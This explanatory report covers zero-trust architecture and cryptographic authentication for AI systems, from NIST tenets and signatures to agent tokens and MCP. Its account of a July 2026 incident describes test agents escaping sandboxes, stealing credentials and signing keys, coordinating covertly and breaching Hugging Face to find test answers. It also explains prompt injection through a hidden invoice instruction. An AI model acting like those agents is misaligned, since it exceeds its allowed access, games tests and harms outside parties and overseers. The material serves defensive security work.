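# Zero-trust architectures and cryptographic authentication of AI models and outputs

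## Zero trust, signatures and attestations: the background

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which a system checks every request for who is asking, from which device, and for what. The system gives nobody access merely because of their network location or because it let them in before. Cryptographic authentication does a related job for data by letting recipients check which key holder vouched for a file, message or picture and whether anyone has altered it since.

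Zero trust and cryptographic authentication both matter to organisations that run AI. A trained model is a set of files containing numbers (its weights), so anyone who copies the files has the model. Agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf, such as reading mail and running code. People often mistake text and pictures generated by models for human work. The basic tools are older than these systems and were first developed for a problem unrelated to AI.

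### The perimeter and its soft interior

When companies began connecting their private networks to the internet in the late 1980s and 1990s, they put a firewall between the two, a device that lets some kinds of traffic through and blocks the rest. Machines inside the network mostly trusted one another. This was partly a way to save labour, because securing one connection was easier than securing every machine. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces this history and cites a 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, whose members saw the firewall as a reaction to the difficulty of configuring large numbers of machines securely.

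An attacker who breaks in with one stolen password or infected laptop is on the trusted side of the network perimeter and can go on to reach the file server, the payroll and the backups. Security engineers call this lateral movement. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide SP 800-207, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) count it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. They add that a perimeter cannot protect remote workers or cloud services, which are outside it.

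Sometimes thieves don't have to break in, because an insider already has access. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) describes the case of Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to the three big US credit bureaus. The job gave him the bureaus' client passwords and subscription codes. A criminal group offered him $60 for each credit report, and he programmed a laptop to download them automatically. He left the company in 2000, but the downloads continued until 2002. The bureaus never noticed the theft. Ford Motor Credit Company, one of their customers, discovered it after looking at its bills and hearing from victims. The US government estimated that the group stole about 30,000 identities and at least $2.7 million.

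All those downloads used a valid password. A system that checked each request against a current staff list and a register of known devices could have blocked the laptop on either check after Cummings left. It would have been less effective against anything he took while still employed, when he had a legitimate reason for access. Almost the only defence against that is to limit how much one help-desk worker can reach.

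### How the idea got its name

Engineers knew about the soft interior early on. Bill Cheswick, describing the gateway he had built at AT&T in 1990, warned that the result was "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". In 2003 a group of security chiefs from large, mostly British companies founded the Jericho Forum to campaign against reliance on the perimeter. They called the alternative "de-perimeterisation", a term from a 2001 paper by Jon Measham of the Royal Mail. One founder, Paul Simmonds, told Spencer and Pizio that his company's firewall had held some 2,500 undocumented rules and that he did not know what they were. The Jericho Forum (2007) issued a set of principles it called "commandments", including one that every device must be able to maintain its own security policy on an untrusted network.

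John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, supplied the name "zero trust" in 2010. Spencer and Pizio find little in his papers that was new to people who had followed the Forum, which he credited in a footnote. They also point out that he misremembered the history when he presented the "chewy centre" as something a generation of professionals had wanted. His contribution was the name, which became popular. NIST published its guide in 2020, and in May 2021 President Biden gave the heads of federal agencies 60 days to draw up plans for adopting zero trust.

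Whether zero trust is something one can buy is still disputed. In *Zero Trust at 15*, Kindervag (2025) calls it a strategy that resisted becoming a product. Spencer and Pizio think the name became popular partly because it showed vendors how to sell the idea. Both views can be right. For a later practice guide, NIST and 24 collaborators built 19 example systems from commercially available technology, which suggests that the parts are for sale but someone still has to design the whole system.

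### What NIST means by zero trust

Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of concepts for making accurate decisions about each request, with as little uncertainty as possible, on a network that the designer treats as already compromised. Each decision should follow least privilege, meaning that a person or program gets only the access its present task needs. A zero trust architecture is an organisation's plan for putting the concepts into practice. The guide sets out seven tenets, in brief:

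1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, including traffic on its own internal network.
3. It grants access to one resource for one session, and access to that resource does not carry over to another.
4. A dynamic policy governs access. It takes in the requester's identity and the state of the device, and may also weigh the time of day or unusual behaviour.
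5. The organisation monitors the security of every device it owns or works with, and trusts none of them by default.
6. Authentication (who is this?) and authorisation (may they do this?) come before access, and come round again during the session where policy requires.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

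The tenets of zero trust are looser than the slogan "never trust, always verify" suggests. The definition refers to each request, while the third tenet refers to each session and allows that the requester may have been checked only "sometime recently". Rose and colleagues call the tenets an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach.

In a zero-trust architecture, a policy decision point decides whether to allow each request, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. When an engineer requests a file of model weights, for example, the enforcement point in front of the storage holds the request and forwards it to the decision point. There, a policy engine checks the request against the organisation's rules and the available information about the engineer's account and laptop, then logs its decision. If it approves the request, the decision point's other part, the policy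 administrator, issues a credential for that session and instructs the enforcement point to open the connection. If the laptop later turns out to be infected, the engine can withdraw its approval and the enforcement point cuts the connection. All these control messages travel on a separate channel from the data.

NIST calls the area past the enforcement point the implicit trust zone and compares it to an airport boarding area. Passengers, staff and aircrew there are all trusted equally because they passed the security checkpoint, which cannot apply further rules to them once they are through. Designers should therefore make the zone as small as they can by moving the check closer to the resource, as if each gate had its own screening. The zone never disappears entirely, so "zero" is an aspiration. Attackers can also target the checkpoint itself. Rose and colleagues list subversion of the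 decision process among the threats to a zero trust system, alongside stolen credentials.

Researchers have begun to apply zero trust to AI. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which several language models work together. It describes a kind of lateral movement with no counterpart in ordinary networks, in which an attacker who compromises one model can turn its output into a malicious instruction for the next. The paper proposes checking every data request, tool call and message between models, and giving each task to a model with no more capability than the task requires. It also calls for formal verification of every input and output, which is more doubtful because free text seldom comes with a specification to verify it against.

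NIST says its zero-trust tenets apply to work within an organisation or with its partners, but not to the anonymous public, on whom an organisation cannot impose its internal policies. Someone who downloads a published model or sees a picture on a social network is outside the reach of access control, so the evidence of authenticity has to come with the file.

### Hashes, codes and signatures

The simplest such evidence is a hash, a short fixed-length value that a public algorithm computes from data of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Hashes are useful because nobody should be able to find data that produces a given hash, or two different pieces of data with the same hash. With SHA-256, finding two such pieces by brute force would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than any computer can make.

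Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone can do it. An attacker who replaces a file on a website can also replace the hash printed beside it, and a visitor who checks the file against the hash will find that they match. Tying the hash to a particular party requires a key.

A message authentication code does this with a key that two parties share. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the key *k* and the message *m*. The receiver, who also has *k*, repeats the computation and checks that the tags match. The method is fast and suits two services inside one company. But the receiver could have produced the same tag, so it can't prove to an outsider who wrote the message. The method also doesn't suit a publisher with a large public audience, because every reader would need the key and could then forge tags.

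Digital signatures need no shared secret. The signer generates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Only the holder of the private key can make a signature, which anyone can then check with the public key. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023), the current US standard, says signatures can be used to detect unauthorised changes, authenticate the signer, and prove to a third party that the signer signed. This last use, called non-repudiation, is weaker if the signer can plausibly claim that somebody stole the key. NIST lists software distribution among the intended applications, and publishing a model is much the same problem.

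A toy case shows the mechanics. A publisher has a file that contains only the word "hello". Its SHA-256 hash begins 2cf24dba. To keep the arithmetic small, take just the first two digits, 2c, which make 44 in decimal. The publisher uses RSA, an old and still common signature algorithm, with a public key made up of the numbers 119 and 5 and a private key of 77. To sign, the publisher raises 44 to the power 77, divides by 119 and keeps the remainder:

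44<sup>77</sup> mod 119 = 11

The signature is 11, and the publisher releases it with the file. To check it, a user raises 11 to the public exponent, 5, which gives 161,051. Dividing that by 119 leaves a remainder of 44. The user also hashes the file and gets 44, so the check passes.

Now an attacker changes one byte, turning "hello" into "Hello". The hash of the new file begins 185f8db3, which doesn't resemble the old one, and its first two hexadecimal digits, 18, equal 24 in decimal. Applying the public key to the signature still gives 44, so the check fails. To pass it, the attacker would need the signature for 24, which requires the private key.

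With numbers this small, the attacker can work out the private key. The factors of 119 are 7 and 17, and (7 − 1) × (17 − 1) = 96. The private key is 77, because 5 × 77 = 385, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 96. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are expected to take too long to factor in practice, and real schemes sign the whole hash with added padding.

All signatures rest on an expectation of this kind about hard mathematics, so a valid signature is good evidence only as long as its algorithm holds. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two AI companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect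 NIST's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to withstand quantum computers. Newer schemes can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with one of the company's models, that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. The US National Security Agency has told operators of national security systems to identify where they rely on digital signatures, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

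### Certificates and attestations

The user in the example had to know that the numbers 119 and 5 belonged to the publisher. Otherwise, an attacker could generate a new pair of keys, sign the altered file and offer the new public key under the publisher's name, and the signature check would succeed.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation, device or program. The signer is usually a certificate authority, an organisation that checks such claims. Someone must also vouch for the authority's own key, and this chain ends at a small set of root keys that browser and operating system makers install in advance. Users trust these root keys without checking them, which makes the keys a sort of implicit trust zone. Website certificates work this way, and Sigstore, a service for signing software, issues short-lived certificates to publishers.

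An attestation is a signed statement about something other than a key, such as how a piece of software was built, which data went into a model, or what code a machine is running. Its value depends on who signs it and what the signer could observe. When developers attest to their own training runs, others still have to take their word for it. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of a processor, can instead measure the code loaded into it and sign the result with a key that the machine's operator cannot access.

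### What a valid signature leaves open

People often take a successful check to mean more than it does, because four properties run together in ordinary speech.

Integrity means that the data has not changed since some reference point. A matching hash establishes this if the hash itself came from a trusted source. Authenticity means that the data comes from the holder of a particular key. A signature establishes this, and a certificate links the key to a name, but anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures. Provenance is the data's history, such as which company trained a model and on what data, or which camera took a picture and when. A signature alone does not establish provenance, because a company can download a rival's model, sign the files and publish them as its own work, and every signature will be valid. Establishing provenance requires attestations about the steps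 that produced the file. Content Credentials, a standard for signed records on media files, apply this idea to pictures and recordings.

A valid signature does not show that content is true or that a model is safe. A publisher can sign a model that it deliberately trained to have a hidden fault, a photographer can sign an unretouched picture of a staged scene, and a company can sign a wrong answer from its model. In each case the signature and the history are genuine. A stronger algorithm or longer key would not help, because the signature covers the exact bytes the signer meant to release.

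Kindervag similarly argued in 2010 that people can know only what network packets contain, and that packets hold no evidence of the sender's intentions. Cummings's passwords, for example, were authentic. A signature does give people who rely on a file someone to hold responsible, and it rules out tampering by anyone without the key. But they need other means, such as testing the model or checking the story, to decide whether to believe the signer.

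These tools can help answer three questions about an AI system. Which engineers, programs or agents may act on it? Is the model, whether a file on a disk or behind a paid service, the one its supplier says it is? Where did a given output come from?

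## Checking every request in the systems that train and serve models

A company that trains and runs a large model has at least six things worth protecting. Most requests for them come from programs, and each needs only a small part of the whole.

| Resource | Who or what needs access | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Processing programs read raw files and write cleaned ones; training jobs only read | Plant examples that teach the model a hidden fault, or copy private records |
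| Training cluster, the machines that compute the weights | Researchers submit jobs; a few administrators maintain the machines | Alter a training run, or copy the weights as they form |
| Weight store | Training jobs add new files; serving and evaluation machines read the model they run | Copy the model or replace it |
| Model registry, the list of versions approved for use | Release engineers change entries; serving machines read them | Point every serving machine at a different file |
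| Inference endpoint, the address that takes prompts and returns answers | Customers and the company's own applications | Use the model at someone else's expense, or attack the machines behind it |
| Logs | Every system adds entries; security staff read them; nobody edits them | Read users' conversations, or erase the traces of a break-in |

Read and write access to models need separate rules, because an attacker can steal a model with read access alone but needs write access to tamper with it. An attacker who takes over a serving machine with read access to one model and no write access may steal that model, but can't alter the copy that other machines load. The registry is easy to overlook, but someone who edits a single entry there can change which model customers get without touching a weight file.

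### A serving machine asks for the weights

A serving machine has to fetch the model when it starts, usually with no employee there to type a password. Chandramouli and Butcher (2023), in *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications*, describe how programs in this position can prove who they are. Their guide is NIST's SP 800-207A, a companion to the general zero trust guide, and it covers cloud software built from many small services. Applied to a weight store, the scheme would work roughly like this:

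1. The serving program asks for an identity. A helper program on the same machine checks which software is asking and which account it runs under. If these match a registered entry, an identity server issues a short-lived certificate that ties a name, such as "chat model, production", to a new public key.
2. The program connects to the weight store. Each side shows its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, and the two agree on a key to encrypt everything that follows. This is mutual TLS, a two-way version of the check that browsers make on websites.
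3. A proxy in front of the store, acting as the policy enforcement point, takes the program's name from the certificate and refers the request to the policy decision point, which checks that this service may read this model and that the machine runs approved software with current security fixes.
4. If the request passes, the program gets a credential to read that one model for a few minutes.
5. The proxy lets the file through and logs the service, the machine, the file, the time and the rule that allowed it.
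6. The credential expires, and later so does the certificate. The program then has to go through the first check again before it can open a new connection.

The first step gives the program a workload identity (a workload is any running program or job). The guide points to the SPIFFE standard (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which sets the format of names and certificates so that services in different data centres can check one another. The program needs no stored password to start, because the helper confirms its identity from what it can observe, so someone who copies the program's configuration files gets nothing they can log in with. An attacker who controls the machine's operating system can still feed the helper false information, and some designs guard against this with a signed hardware report of the code that is running.

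Chandramouli and Butcher would prefer services to authenticate at every request, but they accept that this slows responses too much. So services authenticate when a connection opens, and the connection must be short. It usually lasts as long as the certificate, or as little as 15 to 30 minutes. An attacker who takes over the serving program during that time inherits its identity. The proxy can still check what each request would do. In one of the guide's examples, a rule lets one service call another only to read from a single path.

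The proxies must also be impossible to bypass, open to verification, and separate from the application they guard. Preventing bypass is hard for model weights, because someone with access to a backup of the weight store, or an administrator's account on its underlying disks, can reach the same files without going through the proxy.

Even when every step works, a credential's expiry does not affect a model file that a machine has already downloaded. The serving machine keeps a full copy of the model in memory for as long as it runs, perhaps for weeks, and revoking the credential does not remove that copy. The company then has to rely on controlling what the machine can connect to and what it can send.

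### Segments, outbound limits and a second approver

Segmentation divides a system so that each machine can reach only the services its job requires. Machines that process uploaded data, for example, don't need to connect to the weight store or the registry. If those connections are blocked, an attacker who takes over a data-processing machine can't use it to steal or replace a model directly.

A company can set these boundaries by network address or by identity. Cloud software moves between machines, so address rules need constant revision, while identity rules still apply after a move. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend detailed identity rules on top of fairly loose network rules. They don't think identity rules alone are enough yet, partly because some regulations still require network rules.

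Limits on outbound traffic help prevent model theft because models are big. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An attacker who can send out a gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes to copy it. At a megabyte per second, the same copy takes more than eleven days, which gives defenders time to notice. Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, can shorten the copying time. The limit must also apply to the whole cluster, or the attacker can split the file among many machines. Outbound limits help less against tampering, though they may cut off the channel through which an attacker sends commands and gets results.

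Under two-person approval, one employee requests a sensitive action and the system waits until another agrees, so a single stolen account or dishonest employee is not enough to carry it out. This suits rare actions, such as copying weights out of the store, changing a registry entry or merging new training code. Serving machines fetch weights automatically and too often for people to approve each request, so two people approve the access rule once and the proxy applies it. The protection fails if the second person approves everything, or if an attacker gains control of the software that counts the approvals.

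### The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for public download, reported on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company did not yet know whose system it was. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, or more than 160 an hour.

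On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage, and the agents had searched for the test's answers. Other evidence also supports the attribution. OpenAI's staff sent Hugging Face some credentials they had found among the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response.

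The first failure, at OpenAI, was in outbound control. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach a shared service for installing software, which was connected to the internet, and the agents exploited flaws in that service to get out. Many workloads also used the same credential for the service. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that blocking direct access was not enough when a workload could take an indirect path.

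Monitoring had given OpenAI earlier chances to stop this. An alert on 27 June led responders to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the software service. They took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Zero trust calls for both collecting such evidence and acting on it, but the staff who handled the July alert did not know how much the agents had been communicating with one another.

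The agents entered Hugging Face through its dataset processing. They found 14 working user credentials exposed in a public dataset, and they uploaded malicious datasets that the company's processing machines opened. An identity check does little at this stage because the credentials were valid. They would have been useless if they had expired soon after being leaked. Isolation matters more. A machine that opens strangers' files should hold only the secrets it needs for the current file and should be able to send data to very few places.

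The agents also collected credentials for other services from these machines and used them to move further. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes most of the later damage to exposed service credentials and recommends the familiar remedies of least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. Short lifetimes don't stop an attacker who can issue new tokens, and the agents could do this because they had also obtained signing keys. The keys that sign credentials therefore need to be stored where no ordinary workload can read them.

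According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one processing machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A single mistake accounts for much of this. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, says that a shared credential had been misconfigured and carried administrator rights on several clusters. Segmentation by identity can't contain an intruder who steals an identity with access to every segment.

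Elsewhere, least privilege stopped an agent that had taken over a processing machine. The agent used the machine's temporary credential to request the cluster's wider listings and stored secrets, but the cluster denied access. Although the agent was running on the same kind of machine, it got no further because the credential allowed so little.

The agents also downloaded four private code repositories, changed a private repository and opened a draft request to merge code, which nobody merged. A rule requiring a second person's approval applies at this stage, when an intruder with access to source code tries to alter the product.

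Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its published software packages matched their expected hashes. The agents did, however, create their own workloads inside the clusters and copy some private data into public datasets. They also accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test they were trying to pass. The two companies' accounts of the source code seem slightly inconsistent. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes, while OpenAI describes a modified repository and a branch that was later gone. Users of a model hub would depend less on such reviews if publishers signed their files with keys kept outside the hub.

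The intruders moved between clusters over a weekend, and noze reports that several security tools raised signals that nobody connected in time. Hugging Face has since closed the entry route, replaced credentials and arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network isolation, though in August it said parts of its wider security programme were unfinished. It also moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises tighter controls on access to model weights in general, but doesn't say what they are.

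### Published designs and evidence that they work

Microsoft and Anthropic had both published zero trust frameworks for AI in the months before the breach. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, from March 2026, applies three principles (verify explicitly, use least privilege, assume breach) to everything from data collection to the behaviour of agents. Its main product is a workshop that takes an organisation through 700 controls in 116 groups, now with a section on AI. A separate tool checks settings automatically, and Microsoft promised an AI version for summer 2026. Microsoft also offers a reference architecture. The announcement gives no figures on attacks prevented, so the workshop is best regarded as a long checklist, and the tool as a way to see which items an organisation has completed.

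Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), announced in May, sorts controls into three tiers according to an organisation's maturity and tolerance for risk. The announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, while Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. According to Pomerium, which sells access-control software, even the lowest tier requires cryptographic identities and short-lived tokens, and treats permanent keys as a known gap. The middle tier adds mutual TLS and a sandbox for each agent, and the top tier adds identities held in hardware. Every tier relies mainly on identity for isolation, with network segmentation as a backstop, because an attacker who crosses a network boundary can use any service behind it that accepts every caller.

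*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critique of Anthropic's guide, finds the controls competent but objects that the guide names no authors, cites no sources and gets the history of zero trust wrong. It does praise the guide's test of whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. The critic adds that even a tedious attack costs money, because the attacker has to pay to run agents. That is fair, but OpenAI's agents made thousands of attempts at someone else's expense, and an attacker with stolen model access would be in much the same position.

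Chandramouli and Butcher's guide is closer to an engineering design than either company's framework because it specifies where each proxy goes and gives sample rules for services in different locations. NIST's 19 example systems go further because they actually run. Neither measures how many break-ins the architecture prevents.

Government programmes mostly track adoption. The US Department of Defense requires its components to complete 91 zero trust activities by 2027. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has a four-stage maturity model, and Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author worked on federal zero trust projects, says most organisations are still between the first two stages. This is a practitioner's impression without data, but if it is right, a shared credential with administrator rights on several clusters is unsurprising.

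OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, although it improved the monitors with hindsight. After the breach, it also reran the hacking test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, and the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some trials.

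That second result is large, but it concerns what Resilient Cyber calls a soft boundary, one that relies on the model to comply. A hard boundary, such as an expired credential or a closed network route, works regardless of what the model does. If one run in ten would otherwise attack an outside system, a hundredfold reduction still leaves about ten attacks in every 10,000 runs, and in July the agents that found a way out shared it with the others.

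## Identity and delegated authority for AI agents

An agent that reads mail or pays bills usually acts for a particular person, unlike a serving program that fetches model weights, which acts for the company that runs it. The services the agent calls need to identify both the agent and the person. The quickest way to set up such an agent is to give it the person's own password or access key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, calls this a common pattern and describes the problems it causes.

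If Maya, an accountant, gives an agent her login to summarise some invoices, the company's log shows Maya opening the files whether she or the agent did it. If something goes wrong, she can blame the agent, and the company can't use the log to check. The login also gives access to payroll, contracts and her mailbox, though the task needs only one folder. A human assistant with the same access would probably leave payroll alone, but agents try many routes to a goal, and NIST warns that they may use unexpected data, delete whole datasets or pick up forgotten credentials. The company also can't revoke the agent's access without revoking Maya's.

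A long-lived access key is no better, because it works for whoever holds it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used credentials they had found. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* cites an investigation by the research organisation METR, which found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised communication channel and around 700 of them joined the attack. With a log that records only the credential, investigators could identify its owner but not the agents that used it.

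### Passing on part of a user's authority

The alternative is to give the agent an identity of its own, as other programs have, and then lend it a small part of the user's authority. The loan takes the form of a token, a short piece of data that an authorization server issues and other services accept in place of a password. Most systems use OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. An OAuth extension called token exchange handles the lending. In Maya's case it could go like this:

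1. Maya logs in and approves the task, which is to read the third-quarter invoices and send nothing.
2. The agent, her assistant, sends the authorization server two things: the token from Maya's login and its own credential. It requests a token for the file service, limited to one folder.
3. The server checks both, applies the company's policy and issues a new token that names Maya as the user and the assistant as the program acting for her.
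4. The assistant shows this token with every request. The file service checks the server's signature, whether the token is meant for this service (its audience), whether it has expired, and whether its scope, the list of permitted actions, covers the request.
5. The assistant gives one difficult invoice to a second agent, an extractor. The extractor goes through the same exchange, with the assistant's token in place of Maya's, and gets less.

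| | Maya's login | Assistant's token | Extractor's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Maya | Maya | Maya |
| Acting program | None | Assistant | Extractor, called by assistant |
| Permission | Everything Maya may do | Read the folder Invoices/Q3 | Read one file in that folder |
| Lifetime | 8 hours | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |

If the assistant now tries to mail its summary to an outside address, the mail service sees something like this:

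```
Action:   send message to an outside address
Token:    user = Maya; actor = assistant
          audience = file service
          scope = read Invoices/Q3
Result:   refused (wrong audience, no permission to send)
```

A request to the file service for a payroll document would pass the audience check but fail the scope check. Neither check depends on why the agent made the request.

Token exchange allows narrower tokens but doesn't require them. The authorization server's policy determines how much access each agent gets, and a loose policy can give the extractor all of the assistant's access. The standard also treats the list of earlier agents in the chain as informational, and services are supposed to base their decisions on the current actor. Long chains often lose even that list. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, from a company that sells authorization software,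 describes how information is usually lost. Agent A calls agent B, which calls service C, and C receives B's credential but not the limits the user originally set. Draft standards such as Transaction Tokens are meant to carry those limits down the chain.

Some agents don't fit this scheme well. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that one agent may act for several people within a single task. Separate tokens keep their permissions apart, but the agent could still use what it remembers from one person's files to answer another person, and every token check would pass. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a user from those triggered by a schedule or an alarm. The second kind has no user's token to narrow, so the company has to write its permissions from scratch.

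Attackers can still steal tokens. Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen token works, and a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties the token to a private key that the agent must use to sign each request. An attacker who copies the token from a log can't use it without that key. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September.

### Four standards and where they stand

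The most developed standard for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024 as a common way to connect models to tools and data. It builds on OAuth. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, the tool's server plays the part of the file service in Maya's case, and a separate authorization server issues short-lived tokens valid only for that tool server. The client must name the tool server it wants a token for, and the tool server must check that the token is meant for it. Otherwise a malicious tool server could use the tokens it receives elsewhere. WorkOS finds that many implementations still omit these two steps.

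Model Context Protocol (2026), whose current rules date from 28 July 2026, requires each server to publish a document specifying where clients can get a token. It also phases out dynamic registration, which lets an unknown client program sign itself up with an authorization server on the spot. Clients should instead publish a description of themselves at a fixed address and use that address as their identifier.

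Authorization in MCP is optional, and many operators do without it. Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28* reports a May 2026 study in which researchers at Fudan University found 7,973 reachable servers, of which 3,233 (about 41%) offered their tools without a login. The researchers also took a closer look at 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Dynamic registration was at fault in 96.6% of them, so the July revision addresses the right problem, but it keeps the old method for compatibility, and the flawed servers may remain in use for a while.

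The revision also deals with long tasks, in which an agent discovers halfway through that it needs more access. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, a client that requests extra permissions should keep the ones it requested earlier. This spares the user from approving the same thing twice, but a long task's authority tends to grow, which conflicts with least privilege. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for large organisations among the maintainers' priorities for the coming releases.

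Agent2Agent, which Google launched in 2025, is a protocol for agents that call other agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills, its address and the authentication methods it accepts. Since July 2025, publishers have had the option of signing the card, but a signature doesn't show that the card's description of the agent is true.

Websites have a related problem because any program can claim to be a well-known company's bot. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, a bot's operator publishes a public key, and the bot signs parts of each web request, including the destination and a time limit. The signature identifies the bot's operator but not the person the bot is working for. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on the scheme in 2025.

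When an agent makes a payment, there needs to be evidence of what the user agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates" for this. A shopper can sign a mandate that sets limits in advance, such as a product, a maximum price and a deadline, or one that approves an exact basket at an exact price. The merchant and the bank can check the mandate later if the shopper disputes the purchase. The law has not yet adapted to these systems. A payments lawyer quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* says that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents comes, for now, from credit card regulations.

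### When the agent is the one deceived

These checks concern who is acting and what they may do. They can all pass while the agent does the wrong thing, because a language model doesn't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in the text it reads. An attack that exploits this is called prompt injection.

One of Maya's invoices might contain a line, in white type on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the following account should be listed as the payee. The assistant reads the invoice, which it has permission to do, within its 15 minutes and returns a summary with the attacker's account number in it. Maya pays into that account, even though the assistant followed her order to send nothing to anyone and the log is accurate.

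The damage can be worse when the agent has powers that the attacker lacks. Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem, after a case that the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change the billing records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler, using its own permission, overwrote the records. An AI agent can be fooled in this way by any text it reads, not just by a file name.

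### Checking each action

One approach is to authorise each action in detail. Instead of a general permission to "make payments", an agent receives permission to pay up to €400 to one named supplier. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can express this. The check has to run outside the model, so that text the model reads can't influence it.

In their November paper, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured how much such checks add. They simulated eight organisations, each with five agents for university offices such as admissions and financial aid. Each organisation runs a certificate authority for its own agents. When a request comes in, ATI checks the sender's signature and certificate, then whether the agent about to handle it has the approved model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions). It then checks each database read and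 write against three rules, the main one being that no organisation may write to another's records. It logs every action it allows.

In one run without ATI, an agent at the first organisation told the second organisation to mark a student as graduated, and the second organisation saved the change. With ATI on, the same request passed the identity checks, but the policy rule blocked it when the agent tried to save the change.

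Nguyen and Husain tried 14 attacks on five agent models, with five wordings and three repeats, so about 75 trials per attack. With all the checks on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often as before (91% without ATI, 92% with it), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request, which is nothing next to the seconds a model needs to answer. The average hides a very uneven picture:

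| Attack | Stopped without ATI | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials requests a student's grades | 20% | 100% |
| Someone swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone alters the agent's system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Sender resubmits a transaction already processed | 15% | 75% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Advising notes contain hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
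| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

ATI did not change the success rate of prompt injection because nothing in it targets that attack. Resistance depended on the model, with two of the five never resisting and another resisting 93% of the time. All five, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are small or old by late 2026 standards, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

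The perfect scores also need careful interpretation. The simulation ran in a single process, with no network between the organisations, and the model check compared the running model with the approved one inside that process. A 100% score shows that the comparison works when the input is accurate. Without a signed hardware report, a compromised host could falsely report that it was running the approved model. Nguyen and Husain ran the attacks on only two of the six agent frameworks they support. For three of the attacks, they inferred some results rather than testing them, though the 11 attacks they ran at every stage show a similar rise, from 40% to 80%. A panel of five AI models judged the outcomes, and four of them were also among the models under test. The released software is separate from the testbed, so the figures don't apply to it directly.

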